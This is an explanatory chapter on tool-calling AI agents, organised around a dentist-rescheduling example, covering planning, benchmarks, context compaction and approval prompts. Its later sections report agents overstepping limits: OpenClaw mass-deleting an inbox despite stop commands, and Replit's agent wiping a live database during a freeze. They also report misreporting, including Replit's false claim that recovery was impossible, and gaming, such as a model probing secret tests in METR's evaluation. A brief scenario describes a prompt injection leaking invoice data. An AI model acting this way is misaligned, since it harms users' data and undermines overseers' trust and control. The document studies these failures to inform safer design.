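The speaker has to wait while the loop runs. If the agent looks up Jon and checks the calendar in the same round, the dentist request takes four rounds of calls and a closing reply, so the model runs five times. In longer tasks, the agent may also lose track of the original instruction as results accumulate.

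### A full plan first

A planning agent writes out all five steps before making any calls, so a developer can check the plan for a missing message or an impossible order before anything happens. But if the plan is "move to Tuesday, then text Jon the Tuesday time", and the move fails but the software carries on, Jon gets the wrong time. The software should stop when the move fails and have the model revise the remaining steps.

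*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, mostly from 2025, on writing whole plans and on choosing the next one to three steps after seeing earlier results. All 12 did worse on whole plans. The gap was small for GPT-5, which scored 77.4% on next steps and 74.5% on whole plans, but larger for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (77.3% and 64.1%) and GPT-4o (57.6% and 19.5%).

The higher scores cover only a few steps, so these results don't show that working step by step finishes more tasks. The chance of an error grows with each step, as it does with each dictated value. At 77% accuracy per step, an agent would get five independent steps right only about 27% of the time. Every model's accuracy also fell as it had to predict more steps ahead.

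The most common fault in GPT-5's whole plans was breaking an explicit instruction or restriction, which happened in 16.4% of cases. Another 6.3% had faulty logic, such as a step that came before something it depended on. A language model judged the plans, so these rates are approximate.

Sun and colleagues also had three models carry out 400 tasks with and without a plan. Writing a plan first raised scores in five of six comparisons, by 0.5 to 11 points on a 100-point scale. Having another model criticise the plan before the agent acted added 3 to 7 points in all six. The critic, Gemini 3 Pro, seems to have had information about the correct solution, which its instructions told it not to reveal. An agent criticising its own plan might therefore not do as well.

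Having a model critique its own output can raise or lower its accuracy. When InternVL3.5-241B used a list of common errors to revise its output, its accuracy rose from 22% to 51% on whole plans but fell from 79% to 72% on next steps. A developer could reasonably have the agent review the plan once, then let it respond to results without reviewing every call.

### Writing a program

The model can also write a short program that makes several calls itself:

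```python
week = list_events("2026-12-07", "2026-12-13")
friday = [e for e in week
          if e.kind == "dentist" and e.date == "2026-12-11"][0]
moved = None
for slot in find_slots(friday.practice, "2026-12-14",
                       "2026-12-18", "15:00"):
    if move_event(friday.id, slot.start).ok:
        moved = slot.start
        break
print(moved, find_contact("Jon"))
```

If the Tuesday slot is gone, this program moves on to Wednesday without running the model again. It then stops and returns the new time and the list of contacts, so the model can pick Jon Reyes and write the message. The model runs three times, once each to write the program, the message and the reply.

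A worse program might try only the first slot and then send the message. If the move fails and move_event raises an error that stops the program, the message never goes out and the model can try again. But if move_event only returns a failure value and the program doesn't check it, Jon gets a text about a booking that doesn't exist. Taking the first contact from find_contact without checking would be equally risky.

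*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence that agents do better when they call tools by writing programs instead of JSON. On 82 tasks that usually needed several tools, the best model tested, a version of GPT-4, succeeded 74.4% of the time with programs and 52.4% with JSON calls. It also needed about two fewer turns per task with programs.

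The advantage is smaller in a newer comparison. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 309 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Eleven of the models did at least as well writing programs as they did writing JSON calls, but many of the differences were within the margins of error. The largest gains were 10.6 points, for GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra. Three older OpenAI models lost 20 to 27 points, mostly because they wrote line breaks incorrectly, so their programs wouldn't run.

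Programs had a clearer advantage when a request needed very many separate calls. Claude Sonnet 5 started leaving out JSON calls somewhere above 70 in a single step, but a program it wrote made all 100. The difference matters for large jobs like renaming every file in a large folder, but not for small ones like moving a dentist appointment.

Patel and colleagues used dummy tools that recorded the arguments but didn't contact any real service. When one call depended on another, the model had to work out the intermediate value itself as it wrote the program. Their test therefore can't show how well programs handle a slot that disappears.

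For most spoken requests, working one step at a time is probably the safest default, because they need only a few tool calls and any result may change what the agent should do next. A program suits the repetitive parts, such as trying each slot in turn.

### Tying the plan to what is possible

Robotics researchers faced a physical version of the missing slot. A language model asked to clean up a spill may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no use to a robot that doesn't have one. For the SayCan system, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gave a kitchen robot a fixed set of skills, such as "pick up the sponge", and scored each one before every step:

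score = usefulness for the instruction × chance of success in the current state

The language model set the first number by estimating how likely the skill's description was to be the next step in a plan. For the second, a separate model trained by trial and error used images from the robot's camera to estimate whether the skill would work. The robot performed the skill with the highest score, added it to the plan and scored all the skills again, until "done" scored highest.

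In a mock kitchen, the robot chose the right skills for 84% of 101 instructions and carried out 74% successfully. Without the estimate of whether each skill would succeed, it chose correctly only 67% of the time. The drop was largest for instructions that depended on the current state of the robot or the kitchen, where correct choices fell from 64% to 18%.

The same calculation can choose the next call after the Tuesday slot has gone. The numbers here are invented.

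| Possible next call | Usefulness | Chance of success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move Friday's appointment to Tuesday at 15:30 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| Move Friday's appointment to Wednesday at 16:00 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 |
| Text Jon that the appointment is on Tuesday | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.099 |

The agent chooses Wednesday, even though the language model rated Tuesday higher. But a high chance of success means only that the call is likely to run. Moving Thursday's appointment to Wednesday would also have a 0.95 chance of success, so the language model's estimate of usefulness has to distinguish the right appointment from the wrong one.

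*StateMirror* applies a related idea to coding agents. Before a call runs, the system works out what must be true for it to succeed and checks those conditions in the agent's working environment. For move_event, this would mean checking that the new time is still free. Another patient could book that time between the check and the move, so the agent would still have to read the result.

### Finding a tool in a large catalogue

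Five schemas fit easily into the context, but a workplace assistant may have hundreds. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, the definitions for a typical set of five workplace services can take up about 55,000 tokens before the agent does any work, and Claude gets noticeably worse at choosing the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50. Anthropic therefore gives the model a search function that loads only the three to five tools a request needs. The company says this typically cuts the tokens used for definitions by more than 85%.

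Extra tools probably do more harm when they resemble the ones the agent needs. An agent might confuse move_event with a tool that moves a reminder, but it is unlikely to confuse it with one that resizes photographs. When Patel and colleagues padded the context to 128 tools with ones from unrelated subjects, the accuracy of JSON calls fell by only 2.3 points on average. Sun and colleagues added two to ten irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones, and the accuracy of GPT-5's whole plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4%, though its accuracy on next steps fell only from 85.3% to 78.7%.

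Searching for tools adds new ways to fail. *SING* (2026) distinguishes three: the agent searches for the wrong thing, the search misses a suitable tool, or the agent finds the right tool but misuses it. For the dentist request, an agent that searched only for "move appointment" would probably find move_event but not find_slots. The speaker never mentioned checking the practice's openings, so the agent has to realise it needs a tool for that.

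*ToolWeaver* (2026) used a catalogue of about 47,000 tools and found that choosing the wrong tool was the first error in 71% to 95% of failures, depending on the type of task. The scoring checked the tool before the arguments, so it didn't count a wrong argument that came with a wrong tool.

### Six kinds of error

The last column of the table shows whether someone could find the error by looking only at the calendar and the sent messages afterwards.

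| Error | Example | Visible afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | looks for openings with list_events, which shows when the speaker is free but not when the practice is | yes, if the move then fails |
| Wrong argument | gives move_event the identifier for Thursday's appointment | yes |
| Wrong order | texts Jon the Tuesday time before moving the appointment | no, if the move then succeeds |
| Missing step | moves the appointment but doesn't text Jon | yes |
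| Extra step | also texts John Reeves | yes |
| Call where none was wanted | calls find_slots when the speaker asks it to phone about parking | no |

Doing the steps in the wrong order may do no harm this time, but it would have if the Tuesday slot had been taken. An extra step can also be harmless, such as reading the calendar again to check that the move worked.

Other researchers divide errors differently. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes ToolScan, a scheme with seven error types. Constrained decoding can prevent four of them: wrong argument names, wrong argument types, invented functions and invalid formatting. ToolScan has no separate type for calls in the wrong order or unwanted calls. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (2026) divides missing steps into cases where the agent changes nothing and cases where it makes some of the required changes and stops. For the person with the dentist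 appointments, the second is worse if the agent reports success, because a moved appointment makes the whole job look finished.

Models also tend to make different errors. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) reported refusals at 24.6% and wrong-tool errors at 8.0% for Gemini-2.0-Thinking, compared with 3.7% and 24.1% for Grok-4, though both models are now old.

### How the Berkeley leaderboard checks a call

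Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, describe a way to check thousands of different functions by comparing syntax trees. A syntax tree represents the structure of a call, with the function's name at the top, its arguments below and their values at the ends. These two calls have different text but equivalent trees:

```python
move_event(event="fri-dentist", new_start="2026-12-15T15:30")
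move_event( new_start="2026-12-15T15:30", event="fri-dentist" )
```

The checker compares the function name, the arguments, and their types and values with a correct answer. If a request needs several calls, one mistake fails the whole request, according to *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025). This check doesn't require running the calls, but it can't show whether they would work. For the dentist request, the checker would have to accept both the Tuesday and the Wednesday time.

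Longer tasks need a different check, because an agent can reach the right result in several ways. The leaderboard's multi-turn tests run the model's calls on one copy of a simulated service and a set of reference calls on another. Kovalenko and Redchych explain that after each user turn, the two copies must be in the same visible state, and the model's results must include every result from the reference calls. The code includes a check on the order of calls, but the developers have switched it off.

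An agent can therefore move Thursday's appointment by mistake, move it back and still pass. But an agent that asks "Jon Reyes or John Reeves?" and waits fails if the reference includes a tool call in that turn, because the simulated user follows a fixed script and never answers.

### Current scores

Kovalenko and Redchych ran the multi-turn tests on 13 models in November 2026. The middle column of the table shows the leaderboard's own score, averaged over four categories of 200 conversations each. In the last column, a conversation also fails if the model repeats a change or takes an unrequested action that deletes something, reaches other people, moves money or has a physical effect.

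| Model | Passed (%) | Passed under the stricter rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 70.1 | 53.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 64.9 | 59.1 |
| xLAM-2-3B | 58.1 | 48.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49.1 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4 | 36.1 |

Llama-xLAM-2-8B, a small open model specialised for calling tools, has the highest official score, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores higher than it under the stricter rule. When the function they needed was missing, the two xLAM models often called another that did something unrequested. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made fewer such calls, but it read data 459 more times than the reference did across the 200 basic conversations. Some of those reads may have been sensible checks, but steps the reference didn't need accounted for about 16% of the tokens Claude processed.

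Single-step scores are generally higher. In Patel and colleagues' August comparison, models using JSON calls got between 66.7% and 86.4% of requests right. Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 72.2%, below GPT-4o's 81.9%. Patel and colleagues used their own scoring program, which compared the arguments with the expected text, so it may have marked reasonable answers wrong for being worded differently.

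Web search and memory tasks make up 40% of a model's overall score on the leaderboard, according to EvalScope's *bfcl v4*, a guide to running the current version. Multi-turn tasks make up 30%, and single-step tests, including those where the model shouldn't call anything, make up the remaining 30%.

Kovalenko and Redchych also tried a simulated user who could answer questions. Claude Haiku 5.5's average rose from 49.1% to 53.5%. In the 101 conversations where the user answered at least once, it passed 29, compared with 11 of the same conversations under the usual rules. Models that rarely asked questions gained almost nothing. The leaderboard may therefore underrate an agent that asks useful questions. Its simulated users also state every value the calls need, except details withheld on purpose, so a high score is weak evidence that an agent can handle a phrase like "next week after three".

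## Keeping to the instruction over many steps

An agent can understand a request, plan it correctly and still depart from it while making the calls. The dentist request needs only five calls, so there is little room for this, but the agent may make them in the middle of a session that has lasted all morning. Other jobs take hundreds of steps. The table lists five ways an agent could depart from a request partway through.

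| What happens during the run | How it could affect the dentist request |
|---|---|
| The software shortens the context, and a restriction drops out | At breakfast the speaker said "don't text anyone until I've seen the message". By noon the agent has no record of this and texts Jon. |
| Later results crowd out the original wording | The practice returns forty openings, some of them in the morning, and the agent books one at 10:00. |
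| The agent forgets one part | It moves the appointment but never writes to Jon. |
| An obstacle leads the agent to widen its task | Other patients take both openings, so the agent moves the appointment to January without asking. |
| The agent reports work it didn't do | The move fails, but the agent tells Jon and the speaker that the appointment is on Tuesday. |

### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, its mistakes are independent, and it never repairs one. Its chance of getting t steps right in a row is p^t:

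- 95% per step: 0.95^10 = 0.60, so ten steps all go right 60% of the time
- 99% per step: 0.99^10 = 0.90, so ten steps all go right 90% of the time

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula round to find the number of steps, H, at which the chance of a flawless run falls to some level s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For an even chance of success (s = 0.5), an agent with 95% accuracy per step can take about 14 steps, one with 99% can take 69, and one with 99.9% can take 693. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show in a test of single tool calls, but it allows jobs ten times as long.

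Real runs don't follow the formula closely, partly because errors cluster. If 95% of all steps are right and every mistake falls in the same 5% of runs, then 95% of ten-step runs succeed, rather than the 60% the formula gives. Agents can also notice mistakes, since a failed call usually returns an error. An agent that immediately repaired half its mistakes would in effect have 97.5% accuracy per step and would complete ten steps correctly 78% of the time.

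Accuracy can also fall as a run goes on. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number, and then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but within 15 turns even Qwen3-32B, the best of those answering without step-by-step reasoning, had made a mistake in more than half its runs.

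The researchers then rewrote the record of earlier turns. When the record contained no errors, smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone does some harm. When it contained wrong totals, accuracy fell further. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled the length well, but errors in the record still lowered their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue a text also continues the mistakes in it.

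Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also allowed much longer runs. In a test of how many numbers a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Large models that answered directly, such as DeepSeek-V3, couldn't get past six.

If its errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one error in every 10,000 steps. But when adding numbers, there is only one correct next step, and nothing changes partway through, as it would if another patient took an appointment slot the agent was trying to book.

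### Tasks measured in human hours

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tests agents on more realistic work. It times skilled people on software tasks, then fits a curve relating each agent's success rate to those times. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the agent is predicted to complete half the time, though the agent itself may finish much sooner.

For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The 80% horizon was only 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The 80% figure probably matters more to someone who leaves an agent to work unsupervised, and even on tasks of that length the agent would fail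 one time in five.

If every hour of work carried the same independent risk of failure, the 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon, or a little under ten hours. The reported gap is wider, which would fit with some tasks suiting an agent better than others, but the confidence interval is too broad to confirm this. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives more direct evidence that failures are concentrated in particular tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third and failed every time at another third, so running it again would not have helped with those failures.

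METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks, so the larger Mythos figure is best read as "long" rather than as a precise number. The tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, unlike most spoken requests.

Newer models can handle longer tasks. On 20 November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to a secondhand account, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update estimates that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

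### Many conditions at once

The dentist request has only a few conditions, but an assistant also has to follow its developer's instructions. *AGENTIF* (2025) tests models on instructions for agents, which average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. Models generally did worse as the instructions got longer or contained more constraints.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) isolates the effect of the number of constraints. The researchers gave 15 models between 1 and 12 constraints, drawn from 36 types, and checked the answers with fixed rules. With seven constraints, the strongest model succeeded less than half the time. Twelve of the 15 models had already fallen below half by three constraints.

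Some of this comes from multiplying probabilities, as before. A model that independently kept each of seven constraints 90% of the time would keep all seven only 48% of the time. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o was given single instructions and followed 98% of those to include given keywords, 87% of those on the number of paragraphs and 73% of those on the number of sentences. Even if the three didn't interfere with each other, it would satisfy all of them only 62% of the time.

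In the 2026 test, however, models became worse at following each constraint as more were added. The decline was about twice as large for constraints on structure as for constraints on wording, apparently because a model has to keep track of structure throughout its answer. No way of choosing or arranging the constraints prevented the decline.

A developer can reduce the number of conditions the model has to keep track of. For example, once the model has passed "after three" to find_slots as an earliest time of 15:00, ordinary software can apply that condition to every opening.

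### Conditions that arrive one at a time

People often add conditions as they think of them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) split complete instructions from existing tests into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Models tended to propose a full answer too early, filling in missing details with wrong assumptions, and then to rely on that answer when the real details arrived.

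*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) puts the drop in performance at about 30% but disputes the explanation for it. The simulated user never corrected a wrong assumption, though a real person often would. Rewriting the scattered conversation as a clearer input recovered much of the loss.

Both explanations may be partly right. A speaker who hears "I've moved Thursday's appointment" will probably object, but by then the calendar has changed. Under either explanation, it helps if the agent rewrites the corrections and answers as one instruction before it calls move_event: "Move the dentist appointment on Friday 11 December to 14–18 December, after 15:00. Leave Thursday's appointment alone. Then text Jon Reyes the new time."

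### What a summary leaves out

A model can take in only a limited amount of text, called its context window. When a long job nears the limit, the software usually has the model summarise the work so far, then discards the history and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. The summaries can be poor because models struggle to use everything in a long history. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) describes a model that produces short and inconsistent summaries of a 96,000-token context.

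A well-known case of an agent ignoring its instructions may have begun with a request to suggest which emails to archive or delete. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, gave this request to OpenClaw, an open-source assistant running on her Mac mini, and added, "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked for weeks in a test inbox, according to Fortune (2026). Yue described what happened with her own email in posts on 23 February 2026, which Willison (2026) reproduces along with descriptions of her screenshots.

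In her real inbox, the agent started deleting messages in bulk. Within three minutes, Yue wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept executing commands, and she had to run to the computer to stop it. Fortune reports that it deleted the entire inbox, although one command in the screenshot excluded recent messages and those on a list to keep.

Yue said the size of the real inbox triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. That is plausible, but it is her own diagnosis. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes posts in which she says she had already deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find and may have missed something. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored three fresh messages telling it to stop. It may not have read them until its current commands finished.

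In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with the open model gpt-oss-120b. They asked it to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told. The software compacted the context at 100,000 tokens, and a scripted user then wrote something like "continue". Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards.

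The summary kept the restriction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 (8%), compared with 28 of the other 75 (37%), which is good evidence that the missing restriction mattered. But when the user repeated the restriction straight after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one session, the summary recorded a request for suggestions as an instruction to delete promotional and spam emails.

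In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted restrictions and preferences into long conversations. The compaction methods kept only 17% of them on average, a figure lowered by two methods that didn't use a language model to summarise and kept almost none. GPT-5.4-mini kept from 6.7% to 98%, depending on the conditions. Calling a restriction important, or saying that it applied for the rest of the session, helped only somewhat.

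Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, also found losses with stronger models. They had coding agents recreate existing programs under three rules against cheating: no copying, no internet access and no wrapping of the original program. On average, one of the three rules was missing from the first summary and two from the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 1.8 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.7, even though they were prompted to include constraints that should persist.

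The amount of compaction barely affected the agents' scores on these programming tasks, because the agents could reread their work from disk. The rules, however, were only in the context. A developer who looked only at the scores would have concluded that compaction did no harm. Compaction didn't start the cheating, though, since the agents that broke the rules had begun before the first summary.

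Salle and colleagues also examined 44 coding sessions with real users. Compaction kept 81% of what the users had asked for, much more than in Wang and colleagues' test. Those users were mostly discussing one project, while Wang and colleagues inserted their restrictions into long and often unrelated material. The summaries lost 6% of the requests about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

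The same pattern would be bad for the dentist request, because a summary that read "move Friday's dentist appointment to next week and tell Jon" would look complete even though it left out "don't text anyone until I've seen the message".

### Getting round an obstacle

An agent may also go beyond its instructions while they are still in its context. METR (2026) saw this when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, in an evaluation whose write-up OpenAI reviewed and approved. The model sometimes cheated, which METR defines as getting a better result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task disallows, instead of solving the task within its limits. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what a secret set of tests contained. In another, it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than with any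 public model it had run on the same agent software, and its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted those runs.

An agent that oversteps its instructions can damage a business. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had declared a freeze, meaning that the agent was to change nothing. According to SaaStr's account, the agent got empty results from a database query and then ran commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Fortune (2025) also reported the deletion.

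SaaStr says it had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to make changes, but the agent still ran a command that destroyed live records. This could have happened even if no summary had dropped the instruction, because nothing in the software enforced it. The command would have been harmless in a test copy, but the app used a single database for development and live data. SaaStr accepts some of the blame for not realising this.

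SaaStr describes the agent as "panicking" at the empty results. The sequence of commands is much better evidence than any explanation based on motive, including one the agent gives when asked. A model writes an explanation of its behaviour the same way it writes any other text.

### Reports of work that didn't happen

After the deletion, Replit's agent told its users that it had destroyed every version of the database and that they couldn't restore it. This was false, and SaaStr later recovered the data. The false report could have done more damage than the deletion, because anyone who believed it would have stopped trying to restore the database. The agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may have made up a plausible answer.

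Lemkin had already complained, in posts from 17 July quoted by TechTarget, that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports and misreporting the results of a test.

These complaints come from one customer, so we can't tell from them how often such reports occur. In controlled tests, Liu and colleagues found that agents acted and then denied it in 2.6% of tasks where they should have stopped, and He and colleagues found voice agents making up results for tools that were still running.

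In the dentist example, an ordinary error can lead an agent to give a false report. The agent plans to move the appointment to Tuesday and then text Jon. The move fails, and the error comes back among other results. When the agent writes its closing sentence, the context contains the plan, the Tuesday time and a message to Jon saying "Dentist now Tuesday 15:30". Only one short line shows that the move failed. If the model overlooks that line, it tells the speaker that everything is done.

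### Keeping the request outside the model

The simplest protection against compaction is to exempt the original request. The agents in *RECAP* (2026) keep their original task prompt, word for word, through every compaction and add the summary after it. This works when the speaker states all the conditions at the start, but it wouldn't preserve one added later.

Wang and colleagues handled later conditions with a second, small model that reads only what the user says and copies any restriction into a separate list. The software adds this list to the context after each compaction. The list kept 90–95% of the restrictions. With it, the main model answered between 93% and 96% of test questions in line with the restrictions, up from about 54%, which is close to guessing because each question had only two possible answers.

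For the dentist request, the software could keep a checklist like this and show it to the model before every call. The last column shows its state after the move to Tuesday fails.

| Item | Evidence that it holds | State |
|---|---|---|
| Friday's appointment is at a new time next week, after 15:00 | list_events shows the new time | not done |
| Thursday's appointment is unchanged | list_events shows 10 December at 09:00 | holds |
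| Jon Reyes has the new time | send_message succeeded, and the text matches the calendar | waiting for the move |

Ordinary code should update the list after reading the calendar and the sent messages. If the model could tick off its own items, it would also tick off any step it had wrongly reported as done. Checking the state after each step also catches mistakes while they are still easy to fix, but every extra lookup makes the speaker wait longer. For a short request, the agent could check only after calls that change something.

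The checklist makes it harder for the model to overlook a condition but can't make the model obey it. Wang and colleagues' agent deleted emails in 13 sessions even though the restriction had just been repeated, and writing an instruction in capital letters, as Lemkin did, doesn't enforce it either. A restriction that matters should therefore also be built into the software that runs the calls.

After the deletion, Replit gave each app separate databases for development and live use. According to Replit's documentation, the agent now reads live data through a read-only copy, so for most apps it can't change that data. The company also added a mode in which the agent can discuss plans without editing anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that they would enforce a freeze, since an agent outside that mode can still edit the code.

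Software could disable an email assistant's delete function until the user grants permission. In the dentist example, it could block send_message until move_event has succeeded, and take the time from the calendar instead of from the model. Jon then wouldn't be told about a Tuesday appointment that the practice hadn't booked. These checks wouldn't stop a text with the correct time from going to John Reeves instead of Jon, so the software would also have to restrict the recipient to the contact the speaker confirmed.

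## Confirming actions and recovering from mistakes

Software can stop an agent from texting Jon before the appointment has moved, but it can't determine whether the speaker would be happy with the text. The agent should therefore ask for approval before some actions. It asks when it has a complete tool call ready, so that the speaker can check the call before it takes effect. A clarifying question, by contrast, settles what the speaker meant.

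### Which actions need approval

The need for approval depends on whether anyone can reverse the action, what a mistake would cost, and whether it affects other people.

| Action | Reversible? | Possible cost of a mistake | Other people affected | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the calendar or contacts | nothing to reverse | a short delay | none | not needed |
| Move Friday's appointment | usually, while the old time is free | a missed appointment | the practice | not needed if the agent reports the change |
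| Text Jon Reyes | no | the wrong person gets private news | Jon | needed, unless the speaker has already approved the recipient and the content |
| Pay for a dinner order | sometimes, perhaps for a fee | the price of the order | the restaurant | always needed |

The speaker has already asked the agent to move the appointment and send the text, but hasn't heard the details the agent filled in, such as the day and the wording. A reversible action can also become irreversible. If the practice has a waiting list for Friday, for example, the agent may not be able to undo the move a minute later.

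*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action, with stronger warnings or extra confirmation when recovery would be difficult.

Google's Gemini has similar categories when it operates Android apps. According to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, Gemini may pause for the user to take over and enter a password or payment details, or finalise a transaction. It aims to ask for confirmation before it messages a driver or changes a delivery address. The user places a food order on the screen, as in the Grubhub demonstration, so a misheard "yes" shouldn't trigger a purchase.

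Brooks (2026) tells users in *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence* that only the final confirmation is left for them. Google is more cautious on its help page. It warns that Gemini may complete a purchase without permission and advises users to monitor its work, which they can't do while driving.

### What the speaker needs to hear

"Shall I go ahead?" is a bad request for approval because the speaker may say yes while thinking of a different person or day than the agent has in mind. A better one is "Shall I text Jon Reyes that your dentist appointment is now Tuesday the 15th at half past three?" If the agent hasn't yet asked which Jon the speaker meant, this question can settle that too.

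*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such detail helps. In the study, 80 volunteers approved or denied an agent's requests on a screen. Each person used one of four kinds of prompt and saw six harmless requests and six that broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
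|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of reorganising it is uncertain, because the adjusted difference could be anything from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. People also became slightly less willing to approve harmless requests.

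In one scenario, a user wanted an auditor to receive only summary totals, but malicious instructions in a supplier's note led the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asked to send that file to the auditor, and both the file name and the recipient looked fine. Similarly, the question "Shall I text Jon Reyes the new time?" would sound just as reasonable if the move had failed.

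A confirmation, like the text itself, should therefore take its facts from the tool results. Hossain and colleagues also tie each approval to the exact arguments the user reviewed. If the user approves a move to Tuesday and that opening disappears, the approval doesn't cover a move to Wednesday.

### Explicit, implicit or afterwards

In explicit confirmation, the agent asks the speaker before acting. In implicit confirmation, it includes its interpretation in its next reply and continues unless the speaker objects. The agent can also act immediately and offer to undo the action.

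| Method | Example | If the speaker says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | "Shall I text Jon Reyes that it's now Tuesday at half past three?" | the agent doesn't send the text |
| Implicit | "For Friday's dentist appointment, would you like Tuesday or Wednesday?" | the agent still assumes Friday |
| Act and offer to undo | "I've moved Friday's dentist appointment to Tuesday at half past three. Shall I leave it there?" | the change stands |

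Implicit confirmation is quick, but it depends on the speaker noticing any mistake and interrupting. Skantze (2007), in *Making grounding decisions*, analysed conversations between 16 Swedish speakers and a system that guided them through a virtual city. When the system implicitly confirmed something it had misheard, users failed to correct it 82% of the time. When it explicitly asked about a correct interpretation, they failed to confirm it 33% of the time, but the system then only had to ask for the information again.

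Skantze thinks users often didn't recognise what the system's very short phrases, such as "Red?", were for. A full sentence from a current agent may work better, but the 82% figure is a good reason not to treat silence as consent to send a text message.

### Accept, confirm or reject

Older spoken systems chose between these responses using the speech recogniser's confidence score. A system might accept a result above a high threshold, reject one below a low threshold, and ask the user to confirm anything in between. Nuance's *Understanding confidence evaluation* describes a commercial version of this scheme.

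Developers often set the thresholds by intuition, which ignores the cost of each mistake. Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *A principled approach for rejection threshold optimization in spoken dialog systems*, instead used data from a room-booking system to estimate the costs of misunderstandings and wrongful rejections, and set a separate threshold for each state of the conversation. Skantze extended the calculation to both kinds of confirmation. If p is the chance that the system heard correctly,

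expected cost = p × cost if correct + (1 − p) × cost if misheard

Skantze measured effort in syllables, because the total number spoken was the best predictor of users' satisfaction. Misunderstanding "I want to go to an ATM" adds about 262 syllables, because the system may guide the user to the wrong place. The table applies his estimates to a result that is 90% likely to be right.

| Response | Cost if correct | Cost if misheard | Expected cost |
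|---|---|---|---|
| Accept silently | 0 | 261.6 | 26.2 |
| Confirm implicitly | 3.1 | 218.7 | 24.7 |
| Confirm explicitly | 9.4 | 5.1 | 8.9 |
| Reject and ask again | 15.0 | 0 | 13.5 |

With these costs, the system should accept a destination only when p is above about 96%, reject it below about 47%, and ask explicitly in between. Implicit confirmation is never the best choice, because users fail to correct 82% of the errors. At 90% confidence, it would become the best choice if that share fell below about 22%.

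The thresholds are very different for "I can see a two-storey building". The statement gives the system little information about where the user is, and a mistake adds only about 11 syllables to the dialogue. The system should accept it when confidence is above about 71% and otherwise reject it, without ever asking for confirmation. Skantze hadn't yet tested a system with thresholds set this way.

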